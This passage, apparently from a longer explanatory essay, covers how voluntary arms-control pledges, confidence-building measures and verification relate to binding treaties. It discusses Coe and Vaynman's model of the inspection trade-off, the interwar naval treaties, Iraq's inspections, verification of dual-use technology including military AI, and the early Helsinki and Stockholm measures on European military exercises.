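# Confidence-building measures, verification and the path from voluntary pledges to binding arms control

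## What makes a commitment binding, and what confidence-building and verification add

In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must take part in any military decision involving artificial intelligence (AI), according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). No written statement from the talks contains the agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, VOA), and it is unclear whether it will ever bind either government.

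In arms control, states agree not to develop, produce, deploy or use certain weapons. Much of it begins with a promise rather than a treaty. A government announces that it will stop testing, cut an arsenal or follow a code of conduct, and other governments must decide how much to rely on the announcement. They may settle for light steps that make each other's conduct easier to predict, such as advance notice of exercises or a hotline, or they may insist on inspectors. Some of these promises have become treaty law, others remain promises, and many have lapsed. It is unclear whether the choice between light measures and inspection has much to do with what becomes of a promise.

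### Obligation, precision and delegation

A soft commitment is a state's public promise that creates no legal obligation, such as a declaration, a code of conduct or a moratorium. A binding commitment is an obligation under international law, usually in a treaty in force. Diplomats also call some texts "politically binding", meaning that states undertake to carry them out although they are not treaties. Hardening is the process by which a soft commitment becomes binding.

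Negotiators can choose how strongly a commitment binds, even though a judge must treat a text as either binding or not. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) places any international commitment on three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states, so that others may judge their behaviour by the rules and procedures of international law. Precision is the degree to which the rule makes clear what conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which states have authorised third parties, such as a court or an international agency, to apply the rule, interpret it and settle disputes. Each dimension can vary from low to high independently of the others.

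A treaty can bind its parties to very little. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) is binding law, but most of it only urges states to act in general terms. In arms control, Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires the parties to pursue negotiations in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament. A government that has attended meetings for decades can say that it complies. Abbott and colleagues note that many treaty clauses are too general for anyone to meaningfully assess compliance with them, which casts doubt on their legal force.

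A commitment can also be precise without being legally binding. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War set out rules for security and cooperation in Europe. They specified that the text could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty, to signal that international law did not govern it. Yet the text is fairly precise, and it launched the first European arrangements for notifying and observing military exercises.

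American and Soviet arms treaties score high on obligation and precision but low on delegation. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, for example, is binding and quite precise, but gives almost no authority to any third party. Because no court rules on who has cheated, each government needs evidence to judge for itself. A binding commitment also need not be permanent. Most arms control treaties repeat a clause from the 1963 ban that lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

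Scholars disagree about whether vagueness makes a treaty "soft". Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, use the three dimensions and count an agreement as soft if it is weak on any of them. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, stay closer to lawyers' usage, in which soft law lacks binding force. Lawyers' usage is easier to apply to arms control, because anyone can look up whether a treaty is in force, while its precision is open to argument. Under that usage, the ozone convention is binding even though it is vague, and the Final Act is soft despite its precision.

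### What states give up for legal form

States can follow an arms control treaty that never took legal effect. President Carter signed SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty limiting strategic nuclear arms, in 1979 but did not pursue ratification, and in 1982 the Reagan administration told Moscow that it would not either. Reagan nonetheless announced that the United States would abide by the terms as long as the Soviet Union did. By Guzman and Meyer's account, both governments followed the rules for several years, so a text drafted as binding law worked as a pair of reciprocal promises.

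Governments may prefer a voluntary pledge to a treaty because it is quicker to negotiate, intrudes less on sovereignty, can skip a difficult ratification, and is easier to revise when circumstances change. Guzman and Meyer add a less obvious reason, which they call loss avoidance. A state that breaks a legal commitment loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, but the injured state gains nothing that offsets these losses. Legal form therefore deters some violations but increases the parties' combined losses from those that still occur.

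Whether a treaty is better than a soft pledge can depend on how much extra loss a treaty violation brings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would break a pledge with a probability of 30 per cent and a treaty with a probability of 20 per cent. Either violation does 10 units of joint damage, and breaking the treaty also brings an extra loss from retaliation and harm to reputation. The expected loss under the pledge is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units. If the extra loss is 3 units, the expected loss under the treaty is 0.2 × 13 = 2.6 units, so the treaty is better. If the extra loss is 8 units, the expected loss under the treaty is 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 units, and even two sincere governments would do better with the pledge.

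The same reasoning applies to more than legal form. In *The Design of International Agreements*, Guzman points out that design features that make a promise more credible increase compliance but also make violations more damaging. In arms control, the most important such feature is monitoring. Inspectors discourage cheating, but they also make it harder for two governments to overlook a minor breach that neither wants to quarrel about.

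Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes an agreement's legal form from its substance, meaning how deep a policy change it demands, and from its structure, meaning its provisions for monitoring and responding to noncompliance. On his account, an agreement is either legally binding or not, while depth and structure vary by degree. Agreements range from those that merely confirm what states were already doing to those that demand far-reaching change, and from those with no review to those that set up institutions to watch for violations.

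States can trade these features against one another. A government that worries about the consequences of breaking its word can decline to sign anything binding, sign but promise little, or promise a lot but keep the monitoring weak. According to Shaffer and Pollack, defenders of soft law argue that states will accept deeper cooperation when they need not worry about enforcement. If so, insisting on a treaty may produce a shallower agreement. Depth also differs between parties to the same agreement, because powerful states can usually shape commitments to their liking and leave weaker states to do more of the adjusting.

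The 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia on strategic offensive reductions turned a promise into law. A White House fact sheet that Raustiala cites described it as codifying deep reductions that the two presidents had already announced. We therefore cannot tell from the cuts alone whether making them legally binding had any effect on them.

### Confidence-building measures and verification

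A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, such as a notification, data exchange, visit or hotline, that makes conduct more predictable without itself limiting weapons. For example, Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, to create a hotline to reduce the chance of a war starting by mistake, but it removed no missiles from either arsenal. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a specific commitment, so the commitment must be definite enough to check. A pledge to behave "responsibly" is too vague to verify, whereas anyone with access can check a ceiling on launchers by counting them.

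Confidence-building measures (CBMs) and verification also differ in who controls access. In a typical CBM, the observed state supplies the information or chooses the place and date of the visit. Under a verification regime, the parties agree on the rules of access beforehand or rely on their own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means.

CBMs are voluntary, as Puscas (2022) emphasises in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, so a state that declines to host observers may disappoint its neighbours but breaks no rule. Under a treaty with inspections, an unjustified refusal is itself a breach, and other parties will probably read it as a sign that the state has something to hide.

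A missed notification leads to suspicion and may prompt an awkward question at the next meeting. An adverse finding by inspectors gives other states grounds to accuse, suspend their own performance or withdraw. If the commitment is binding, they can also make a legal claim and take proportionate countermeasures. If it is soft, Abbott and colleagues note, they have only political remedies. Legal form and verification are separate choices, since states can verify a soft pledge or leave a treaty unverified.

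Confidence-building and verification overlap in practice. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, borrows a list of four families of confidence-building measures from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins: information-sharing and communication, measures to allow inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. Inspections are on this list, but they can also serve as verification, depending on how governments use them. Foreign officers watching an exercise are verifying if they count tanks against an agreed limit, and building confidence if there is no such limit.

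Confidence-building measures (CBMs) have modest effects even when they work. CNAS cites the disputed border between China and India, where CBMs did not prevent the clashes of 2020. Both sides did generally refrain from using firearms, consistent with their 1996 and 2005 agreements, and CNAS judges that this restraint probably kept the death toll down. Puscas writes that the usual weaknesses of CBMs are selective implementation, deception and changes of course when domestic politics shift, and that CBMs cannot replace arms control treaties. She also observes that the voluntary nature of CBMs has at times encouraged states to take part and comply.

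The common measures can go on a single scale if intrusiveness means how little control the observed state has over what others learn.

| Measure | What the observing state obtains | What the observed state still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Advance word of an exercise, a test or a launch | Whether to send it, and whether it is true |
| Data exchange | Figures on forces or facilities in agreed categories | The figures |
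| Invited visit | A look at a place of the host's choosing | The date, the route and the right to say no |
| Satellites | Images and signals, with no permission needed | What it keeps under a roof or below ground |
| Routine inspection | Access to declared sites under agreed rules | Which sites it declares |
| Challenge inspection | Access at short notice to a site under suspicion, declared or not | Only such protections as the treaty allows |

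Satellites come after invited visits in the table because the observed state cannot turn them away as it can a visitor. Judged only by entry into a state's territory, they would belong near the top, since they require none. Only routine and challenge inspections count as intrusive verification, which needs access to the inspected state's territory, facilities or records. Governments resist that access most because it can expose secrets useful to a rival while proving compliance (the transparency–security trade-off).

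The measures also depend on one another. Without a prior declaration, an inspector who arrives at a base can report little beyond what is there. If the host has declared forty launchers, the inspector can check the count, and a forty-first would contradict the declaration. Data exchange is a CBM on its own, but once it is combined with a limit and inspections, it supplies the figures used for verification. This is one fairly concrete way a light measure could prepare for a heavier one.

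### How a pledge hardens, and how it fails to

The most straightforward way to make a voluntary commitment binding is a later treaty on the same subject. The standard example, which Abbott and colleagues use, comes from human rights law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, not very precise and institutionally weak. The later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights imposes binding obligations, states them in more detail than the declaration did and creates modest institutions to implement them. A commitment can also keep developing after it becomes binding. Within two years, states added the much more precise Montreal Protocol to the vague ozone convention of 1985, and they later added a procedure for handling noncompliance.

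States may also absorb a measure into a treaty, which makes an existing practice binding. A notification that a government used to send as a courtesy becomes a duty, or an exchange of figures is written into an annex with deadlines. This can happen even when states no longer refer to the original political pledge, and anyone who looks only for a treaty with the same title as the declaration will miss it.

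Custom is a third possibility. Customary international law arises from a general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Pledges have sometimes provided evidence of that belief and helped define the rule, according to the legal scholar Dinah Shelton, quoted by Raustiala. This route is difficult for weapons because governments that announce a moratorium tend to call it voluntary, to prevent anyone from inferring a legal duty.

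Finally, a state can write its promise into domestic law, as a number of countries did when they incorporated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into their constitutions. A statute makes reversal harder, because the government must then persuade a parliament or answer to a court, and it gives domestic groups a law to invoke. It does not by itself give another state any claim, so the pledge is still a soft commitment internationally, though a sturdier one.

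Many pledges take none of these routes. Some stall in talks that continue without advancing the text. CNAS found in 2021 that several parallel dialogues on codes of conduct in cyberspace had produced no substantive success, and that states still could not agree on basic definitions. Other pledges lapse, since a government can end one by announcing a different policy. Guzman and Meyer see this ease of exit as part of the appeal of pledges, because states that doubt whether a rule will keep suiting them want an easy way out. A pledge can also take the place of a treaty when the governments concerned declare themselves satisfied with it and treaty negotiations never start or quietly end.

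A commitment can succeed without becoming binding. Shaffer and Pollack quote Abbott and Snidal's view that states sometimes design soft law as a step towards harder law, but that often it is "preferable on its own terms". A moratorium that holds for thirty years restrains more than a treaty that its main targets never join. A history of a weapon therefore has to record both whether commitments became binding and whether they restrained states.

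### Two claims about soft steps

Some scholars argue that soft steps build the trust and habits that treaties need. Officials who exchange data every year learn what the other side's figures mean. Soldiers who have hosted observers without incident find the next request less alarming, and each side sees whether the other keeps small promises before it has to rely on a large one. Scholars who stress calculation emphasise the information these contacts provide, while those who stress socialisation think the contacts can change how a government sees its interests. If either group is right, we would expect the treaty to come after these steps and visibly build on them.

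The rival claim is that non-binding steps relieve the pressure for a treaty. A government facing demands for a ban can announce principles and get credit for them while giving up little. Campaigners and smaller states then find it harder to argue that nothing is happening. CNAS, which is broadly sympathetic to CBMs, concedes that a general code of conduct for military AI might undercut momentum towards broader cooperation. If the claim is right, the governments most attached to the pledge should be the ones resisting a treaty, and they should cite the pledge as their reason.

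Shaffer and Pollack help explain how both could be right. The older literature treated hard and soft law as alternatives or complements, with soft law preparing the way for hard law or filling in its details. They add that states often use one against the other. A government unhappy with an existing rule may promote a new instrument to blur or undermine it. They insist that legal texts have no effect by themselves, so it is useful to ask who promotes a given instrument and against what.

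They also argue that soft and hard law are likely to develop as complements when powerful states agree and have little conflict over the distribution of gains and losses. When powerful states disagree, each will take its case to the forum that suits it best, and soft and hard law are more likely to work against each other. Smaller states can do this too, and they turn to soft law in particular when they lack the support to obtain a treaty.

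Applying this to weapons requires some caution. *Hard vs. Soft Law* takes its extended example from a trade dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods, in which neither side feared a surprise attack. The paper also deals mainly with soft law that states use against existing hard law. In arms control, the worry is more often that a pledge will prevent a treaty from being written, and a treaty that was never written leaves much less evidence. Still, the prediction is clear enough to check. Pledges should lead to treaties where the strongest military powers want roughly the same thing, and should displace them where they do not.

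A confidence-building measure that comes before a treaty may not have caused it. Improving relations between two governments may lead them both to exchange visits one year and to sign a treaty five years later. Shaffer and Pollack take from Raustiala a related distinction between compliance, which means only that conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the conduct. A state that has finished its testing programme, for example, can comply with a moratorium without changing its conduct.

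Six cases can be compared: conventional forces in Europe, nuclear testing, the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the nuclear programmes of Argentina and Brazil, biological and chemical weapons, and landmines and cluster munitions. Military AI is a seventh, still at an early stage. The cases differ in almost every respect, so it helps to ask the same five questions about each. What did states pledge, and in what words? What could others see of their conduct? Who could refuse a visit, an inspection or a request for data? What, if anything, became binding, and by which route? Did the restraint last through changes of government and worsening relations? The answers then have to be tested against the strongest rival explanation in each case, whether that is a change of regime, a weapon that had lost its military value or a great power that wanted the treaty anyway.

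## Why inspection can make an agreement possible or impossible

A government will hesitate to give up a weapon if it cannot tell whether its rival has done the same, and it will also hesitate to let that rival's inspectors onto its bases. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a formal model of these two worries to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit their arms, even though they could keep the same balance of power and save money. They think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, explains too little, because a state can prove that it is keeping its word by giving the other side enough access. They therefore ask why states so often refuse that access.

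### How the model works

The model has two states with a dispute to settle. One, which we can call the builder, could develop a new weapon in secret. The other, the monitor, would lose bargaining power if that happened.

In each period the monitor either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the builder decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. A builder that accepts can still fund a secret arms programme, which has a fixed chance of succeeding in that period. If the programme fails, the monitor may find out about the attempt before it makes its next offer. It detects some attempts through spies and satellites, and more when it has access to the builder's territory and records. If the programme succeeds, the builder has a strong incentive to reveal the weapon and demand better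 terms.

Without a deal, the builder arms, and the monitor either tolerates this or responds with a build-up or a war. The builder also keeps inspectors out, because whatever they learned would help the monitor in a conflict. As Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix, the builder is not trying to hide the programme, since the monitor already expects one.

Under a deal, the builder agrees not to arm and the monitor offers it better terms in return. If the monitor catches the builder cheating, it withdraws those terms and both sides go back to the outcome without a deal. Cheating does not pay if

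δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: what one unit in the next period is worth today | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects an attempt | To be worked out |
| S | Surplus: what the two states together gain from the deal, compared with its collapse | 1 |
| k | Cost to the builder of one period of arming | 0.05 |
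| G | What the builder gains from having the new weapon, compared with being punished | 4, then 8 |

The right-hand side is the builder's expected gain from cheating for one period, minus the cost of the programme. The left-hand side is its expected loss from cheating. The surplus S is the most the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. The builder loses S if the weapon succeeds and becomes public, which has probability λ, or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it, which has probability τ(1 − λ).

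The values in the table are invented, but they could describe a dispute worth 10 units over time. Without a deal, a conflict would leave the monitor with 8 and the builder with 1, so a deal saves 1 unit. With the new weapon, the builder could obtain 5, which is 4 more than it would get from the conflict. The expected gain from cheating is then −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.31, and the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) = 0.09 + 0.81τ. The deal holds if τ is at least 0.22/0.81, or about 0.27.

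If the weapon is more powerful and would bring the builder 9 units, G is 8. The gain from cheating then rises to 0.67, and τ must be at least 0.58/0.81, or about 0.72. The monitor must now catch nearly three attempts in four, up from roughly one in four. Faster arming has a similar effect. If G stays at 4 but the chance of success doubles to 0.2, the monitor needs a τ of about 0.68.

The level of detection an agreement needs therefore depends on the promise as well as the weapon. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a state skilled in nuclear technology. Holding it to a hundred warheads takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because a few hidden warheads matter much more when the agreed number is zero.

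### The ceiling on openness

If the monitor's own satellites and spies detect enough, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which gives the monitor no new access. If they do not, the states can make an open deal, in which the builder supplies the missing information by admitting inspectors, permitting overflights or reporting on its own activities.

If openness only revealed cheating, states could always make an open deal, however tempting the weapon. With good enough detection, the monitoring state would learn of cheating as soon as it began and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by trying one.

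However, inspections usually reveal more than whether a state is cheating. Inspectors can recruit sources, find weak points in a base's defences or bring home a list of targets. Once the monitor has learned enough, it would gain more by attacking or winning an arms race than by continuing to reward compliance. A builder that foresees this will refuse that much access. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of openness is high enough to deter the builder from cheating and low enough not to tempt the monitor to exploit what it learns.

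An agreement is possible only if what the monitor could get from a conflict while the builder is open, plus what the builder could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming, does not exceed the total value of the dispute. In the example, expelling the inspectors and arming with the weaker weapon is worth about 1.34 units to the builder, so the monitor's gains from a conflict can rise from 8 units to about 8.66 before the deal fails. With the more powerful weapon, the limit is about 8.26. A more dangerous weapon therefore raises the minimum level of detection needed and reduces how much the monitor can safely learn.

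How quickly a state reaches the ceiling depends on what else inspectors see. For the more powerful weapon, if satellites alone give a τ of 0.2 and each further 0.1 of detection adds 0.04 units to the monitor's prospects in a conflict, openness can rise to a τ of about 0.84. That is above the 0.72 that deterrence requires, so a deal is possible. If each further 0.1 adds 0.1 units, the ceiling is about 0.46, which is too low for a deal. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and find that a severe trade-off on either side is enough to block an agreement.

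The model assumes that the monitor punishes any cheating it detects, which governments often fail to do. In a debate about abolishing nuclear weapons, the Carnegie Endowment (2010) argued that verification matters less than enforcement, because even with perfect verification, other states would still have to defeat a determined violator. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived a Soviet radar that violated it. If the monitor in the example acted on only half of the attempts it detected, it would need a τ of about 0.54 for the weaker weapon, and no amount of inspection would be enough for the more powerful one.

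### Warships between the wars

The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 are Coe and Vaynman's main example of closed deals. They limited the size, tonnage and guns of large warships but did not provide for inspections. Shipyards built these ships over several years and mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought inspection clearly unnecessary for counting ships and guns. It knew small excesses in tonnage might escape notice but considered them marginal.

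The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription could enlarge an army quickly, so foreign observers could not tell how strong a rival might soon be. Inspection could have resolved this uncertainty. The Allies had closely supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that this had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any agreement on land or air forces.

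Britain refused inspection because its military stores were nearly empty, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed French security in the Treaty of Locarno, and inspectors would have shown France how little the guarantee was worth. American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. Neither government objected because it planned to cheat.

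The conference records and internal papers that Coe and Vaynman read are good evidence that ease of observation determined which weapons the treaties covered. Coe and Vaynman found little support in them for the rival explanation that states tried to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Governments did argue about which weapons were offensive, but each tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive. Ease of observation was not enough to preserve the treaties. Political changes in Germany and Japan led both to abandon the limits in the mid-1930s, although battleships were still easy to count.

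### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council legally obliged Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and to admit inspectors. American intelligence could not check compliance from outside, so only very intrusive inspections could have reassured Washington. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected and exposed them.

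The United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Coe and Vaynman draw here on research by Gregory Koblentz, who used captured recordings of Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests endangered the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved palaces or security offices.

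Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its refusals to cooperate with inspectors as proof that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Koblentz found a good deal of evidence against another common explanation for the refusals, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, and no evidence for it.

Coe and Vaynman's account of Saddam's motives is convincing for the later years. It is less convincing for the early 1990s, when Iraq had both weapons programmes and a regime to protect, and refusing access protected both. Their further claim, that war would have been avoided if inspections had not threatened the regime, assumes that Washington cared mainly about weapons. If it wanted Saddam gone whatever he did, the two sides had very little to gain from a deal, and no inspection arrangement could have prevented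 the war. Either way, the legal obligation to admit inspectors did not make Iraq willing to accept the access needed to establish whether it had weapons programmes.

Coe and Vaynman find a similar pattern in American–Soviet negotiations. Most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own, and inspections became acceptable once negotiators had narrowed what inspectors could see. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, argues that satellite monitoring succeeded because nuclear systems were large and fixed.

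### Easing the trade-off

States can try to give inspectors the evidence they need and little else. One way is to have a third party do the inspections and report only whether a state has complied. This works if both sides trust the third party to report violations and keep everything else secret. It can fail, as it did when the CIA used the UN teams in Iraq to gather intelligence.

Equipment can also help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) describes research on "information barriers", which let an inspector confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning its design. In Vaynman's view, the equipment must offer demonstrable control, meaning that the inspected state can see for itself that a device collects only what the parties agreed. A more powerful sensor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach if its owner will not reveal how it works.

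Whether states will accept inspection also depends on what the agreement limits. A ban on producing nuclear material requires visits to reactors and enrichment plants, which are few, large and often civilian. A ban on turning that material into a bomb might require visits to any military base where engineers can test explosives. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of civilian plants and left out military bases. Iran might well have refused an agreement that included the bases, though critics called their omission a loophole.

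### Dual-use technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make the trade-off severe. Nearly all military technology has some civilian use, so the paper separates two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from civilian to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors must look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they will see more secrets in doing so if integration is high.

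The authors classified 24 weapon technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring (2 cases in this group) | Nuclear technology: agreements that need intrusive inspection (6 cases) |
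| Many uses | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspection (16 cases) | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements (5 cases) |

Nuclear technology shows that inspection can succeed even when civilian and military uses look alike. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders need to know what goes on inside. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so inspecting one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear know-how. They raised no concern about wider military secrets, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

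Anti-satellite weapons show how inspection problems can prevent an agreement. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. When the Carter administration sought a ban, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the necessary inspections could expose sensitive information. Further talks in the late 1980s failed for much the same reason, while the two governments were agreeing on detailed inspections of missiles.

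Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. Their evidence is suggestive, but they classified the cases themselves, more than half of the cases are in one group, and only two are in the group with the best prospects. The Biological Weapons Convention is also in the dead zone, yet it is a binding treaty. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their argument because states have no good way to verify it. That is fair if the question is whether states can check a limit, but the treaty also shows that states can make a commitment binding without a good way to verify it.

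For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest restricting what states do rather than what they own, since other states can often observe the effects of an attack even if they cannot identify the weapon beforehand. However, this means other states can respond only after the damage is done.

### Who decides what is adequate

The worked example gives a precise minimum level of detection, but in practice governments can only estimate the gain from cheating and the surplus from a deal.

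In the 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that it should detect patterns of smaller violations. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, an essay on a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, calls this the closest thing to an official American test. Engineers cannot apply the test until someone decides which violations are significant and how long a response would take.

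In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher (2003) examines American negotiations on nuclear testing from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that the prevailing assumptions about verification made stable agreement harder. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) concludes from her work that technical evidence can narrow the argument about what verification is adequate but cannot settle it. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt the government was willing to accept rather than a finding from seismology.

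Opponents of an agreement can exploit that doubt. A state could muffle an underground test by exploding the device in a large cavity, but estimates of how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Critics of a test ban could pick the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and conclude that no ban was verifiable. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) similarly concludes that the test-limit talks of 1982 to 1990 showed how people can misuse technical arguments to promote a political agenda. Daley adds that the problem is self-reinforcing, because fear of spying leads to restrictions on access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and opponents cite that doubt when they demand more access.

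Coe and Vaynman see domestic politics as a symptom of the trade-off. In their view, hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off prevents the other side from granting access that would satisfy them. This is plausible for Iraq. It fits the dispute of 1963 less well, because both governments had already accepted some inspections in principle, and it is hard to see how four more visits a year would have changed the military balance. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures, not just the number of inspections. The two views are still compatible if the trade-off limits which agreements are possible and politics determines whether governments accept one of them.

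### Where confidence-building measures fit

Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reporting as a form of openness, so their model also covers confidence-building measures. Because the host decides what to show, a notification or an arranged visit reveals little that would help a rival in war, but it also adds little to the chance of detecting cheating.

CBMs can still make a deal possible when τ is just below the level it needs. If satellites give a τ of 0.2 and data exchanges raise it to 0.3, a deal on the weaker weapon in the example becomes possible, since it needs only 0.27. A deal on the more powerful weapon needs 0.72 and remains impossible. On this view, CBMs should help states agree to modest limits on weapons that are already fairly visible, but not to limits on dangerous weapons that are easy to hide.

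The political scientist Andrew Kydd makes a different argument, that states reassure each other through costly signals, which are gestures that a state with hostile plans would lose too much by making. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that any state gains 4 units from a rival's trust. A peaceful state loses 1 unit in inconvenience by admitting foreign observers to every exercise, but a state preparing a surprise attack loses 6 units because the attack would no longer be a surprise. Only the peaceful state will admit them, so the rival learns something about its intentions even if the observers see nothing of interest. The rival learns very little from a notification because either state can send one at almost no loss.

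Such a signal would have no effect in Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes that each side already knows how tempted the other is to cheat. Without that assumption, the two arguments can be combined. A monitor that does not know whether G is 4 or 8 may insist on a τ of 0.72. If a costly signal convinces it that G is 4, it can accept a τ of 0.27, which its own satellites might provide. Reassurance would then make an agreement possible by reducing how much inspection it needs.

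The interwar and Iraqi cases show why this may not happen often. Accepting inspection is a credible signal only if it harms an honest state less than a dishonest one. Britain had no plan to cheat, and Iraq had stopped its weapons programmes by 1996, yet both found intrusive inspection very damaging because of what else inspectors would see. Such secrecy makes honest states behave like cheats, and American officials mistakenly concluded that Iraq was cheating.

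States may disagree about what a gesture means. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), American negotiators in the early Cold War regarded promises to disarm without adequate control as empty, while the Soviet Union regarded monitoring without disarmament as espionage. If a visit checked no agreed limit, one government could see an intelligence operation where the other saw a friendly gesture.

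Egel and Vaynman argue that rivals can negotiate without trust as long as each believes that the other benefits from the agreement. They note that the confidence-building measures European states adopted at the end of the Cold War outlasted good relations between Washington and Moscow. We would expect measures that require little sacrifice to last, so their survival does not show that they reassured anyone. If a state asked for less monitoring after its rival made a gesture that a cheat would have avoided, that would be better evidence for signalling.

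## Conventional forces in Europe: from notified exercises to treaty limits

NATO planners in the 1970s worried that the Warsaw Pact might use a large exercise as cover for an attack. Soviet-led forces had held manoeuvres in and around Czechoslovakia in 1968 before they invaded it. European governments therefore addressed exercises before weapons. They started with a voluntary promise to announce large manoeuvres, and over fifteen years they moved to a treaty that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft across the continent. This is the best-known case of confidence-building measures coming before arms control, though it is less clear that the measures caused the treaty.

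### From notice to inspection

In the Helsinki *Final Act* (1975), the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) agreed to give each other 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops. The host could choose whether to invite foreign observers, how many to admit and on what conditions. For the Soviet Union, the commitment covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. The OSCE, the CSCE's successor, calls the Final Act politically binding, but the passage on manoeuvres describes notification as resting on "a voluntary basis".

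In September 1981, during the crisis in Poland, the Soviet Union held the Zapad-81 exercise with about 100,000 troops. Its notification left out the exercise's name and the number of troops, both of which the Final Act called for. The United States complained that Moscow had broken a political commitment, but had no right to send inspectors.

A follow-up meeting in Madrid, which ended in 1983, called a new conference to agree on stronger measures that would be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable and applicable to the whole of Europe. The U.S. State Department's official history, *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, calls the last condition a significant step because it extended coverage of Soviet territory from a 250-kilometre strip to everything west of the Ural Mountains.

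The new conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984, and within a week NATO had proposed 45 days' notice, data on where military units were based, and on-site inspection. The Soviet Union wanted general declarations instead, and the two sides argued for eighteen months over which kind of agreement to write. In the summer of 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*, Moscow was still willing to announce only manoeuvres with more than 18,000 troops, while Western governments wanted a threshold of 6,000.

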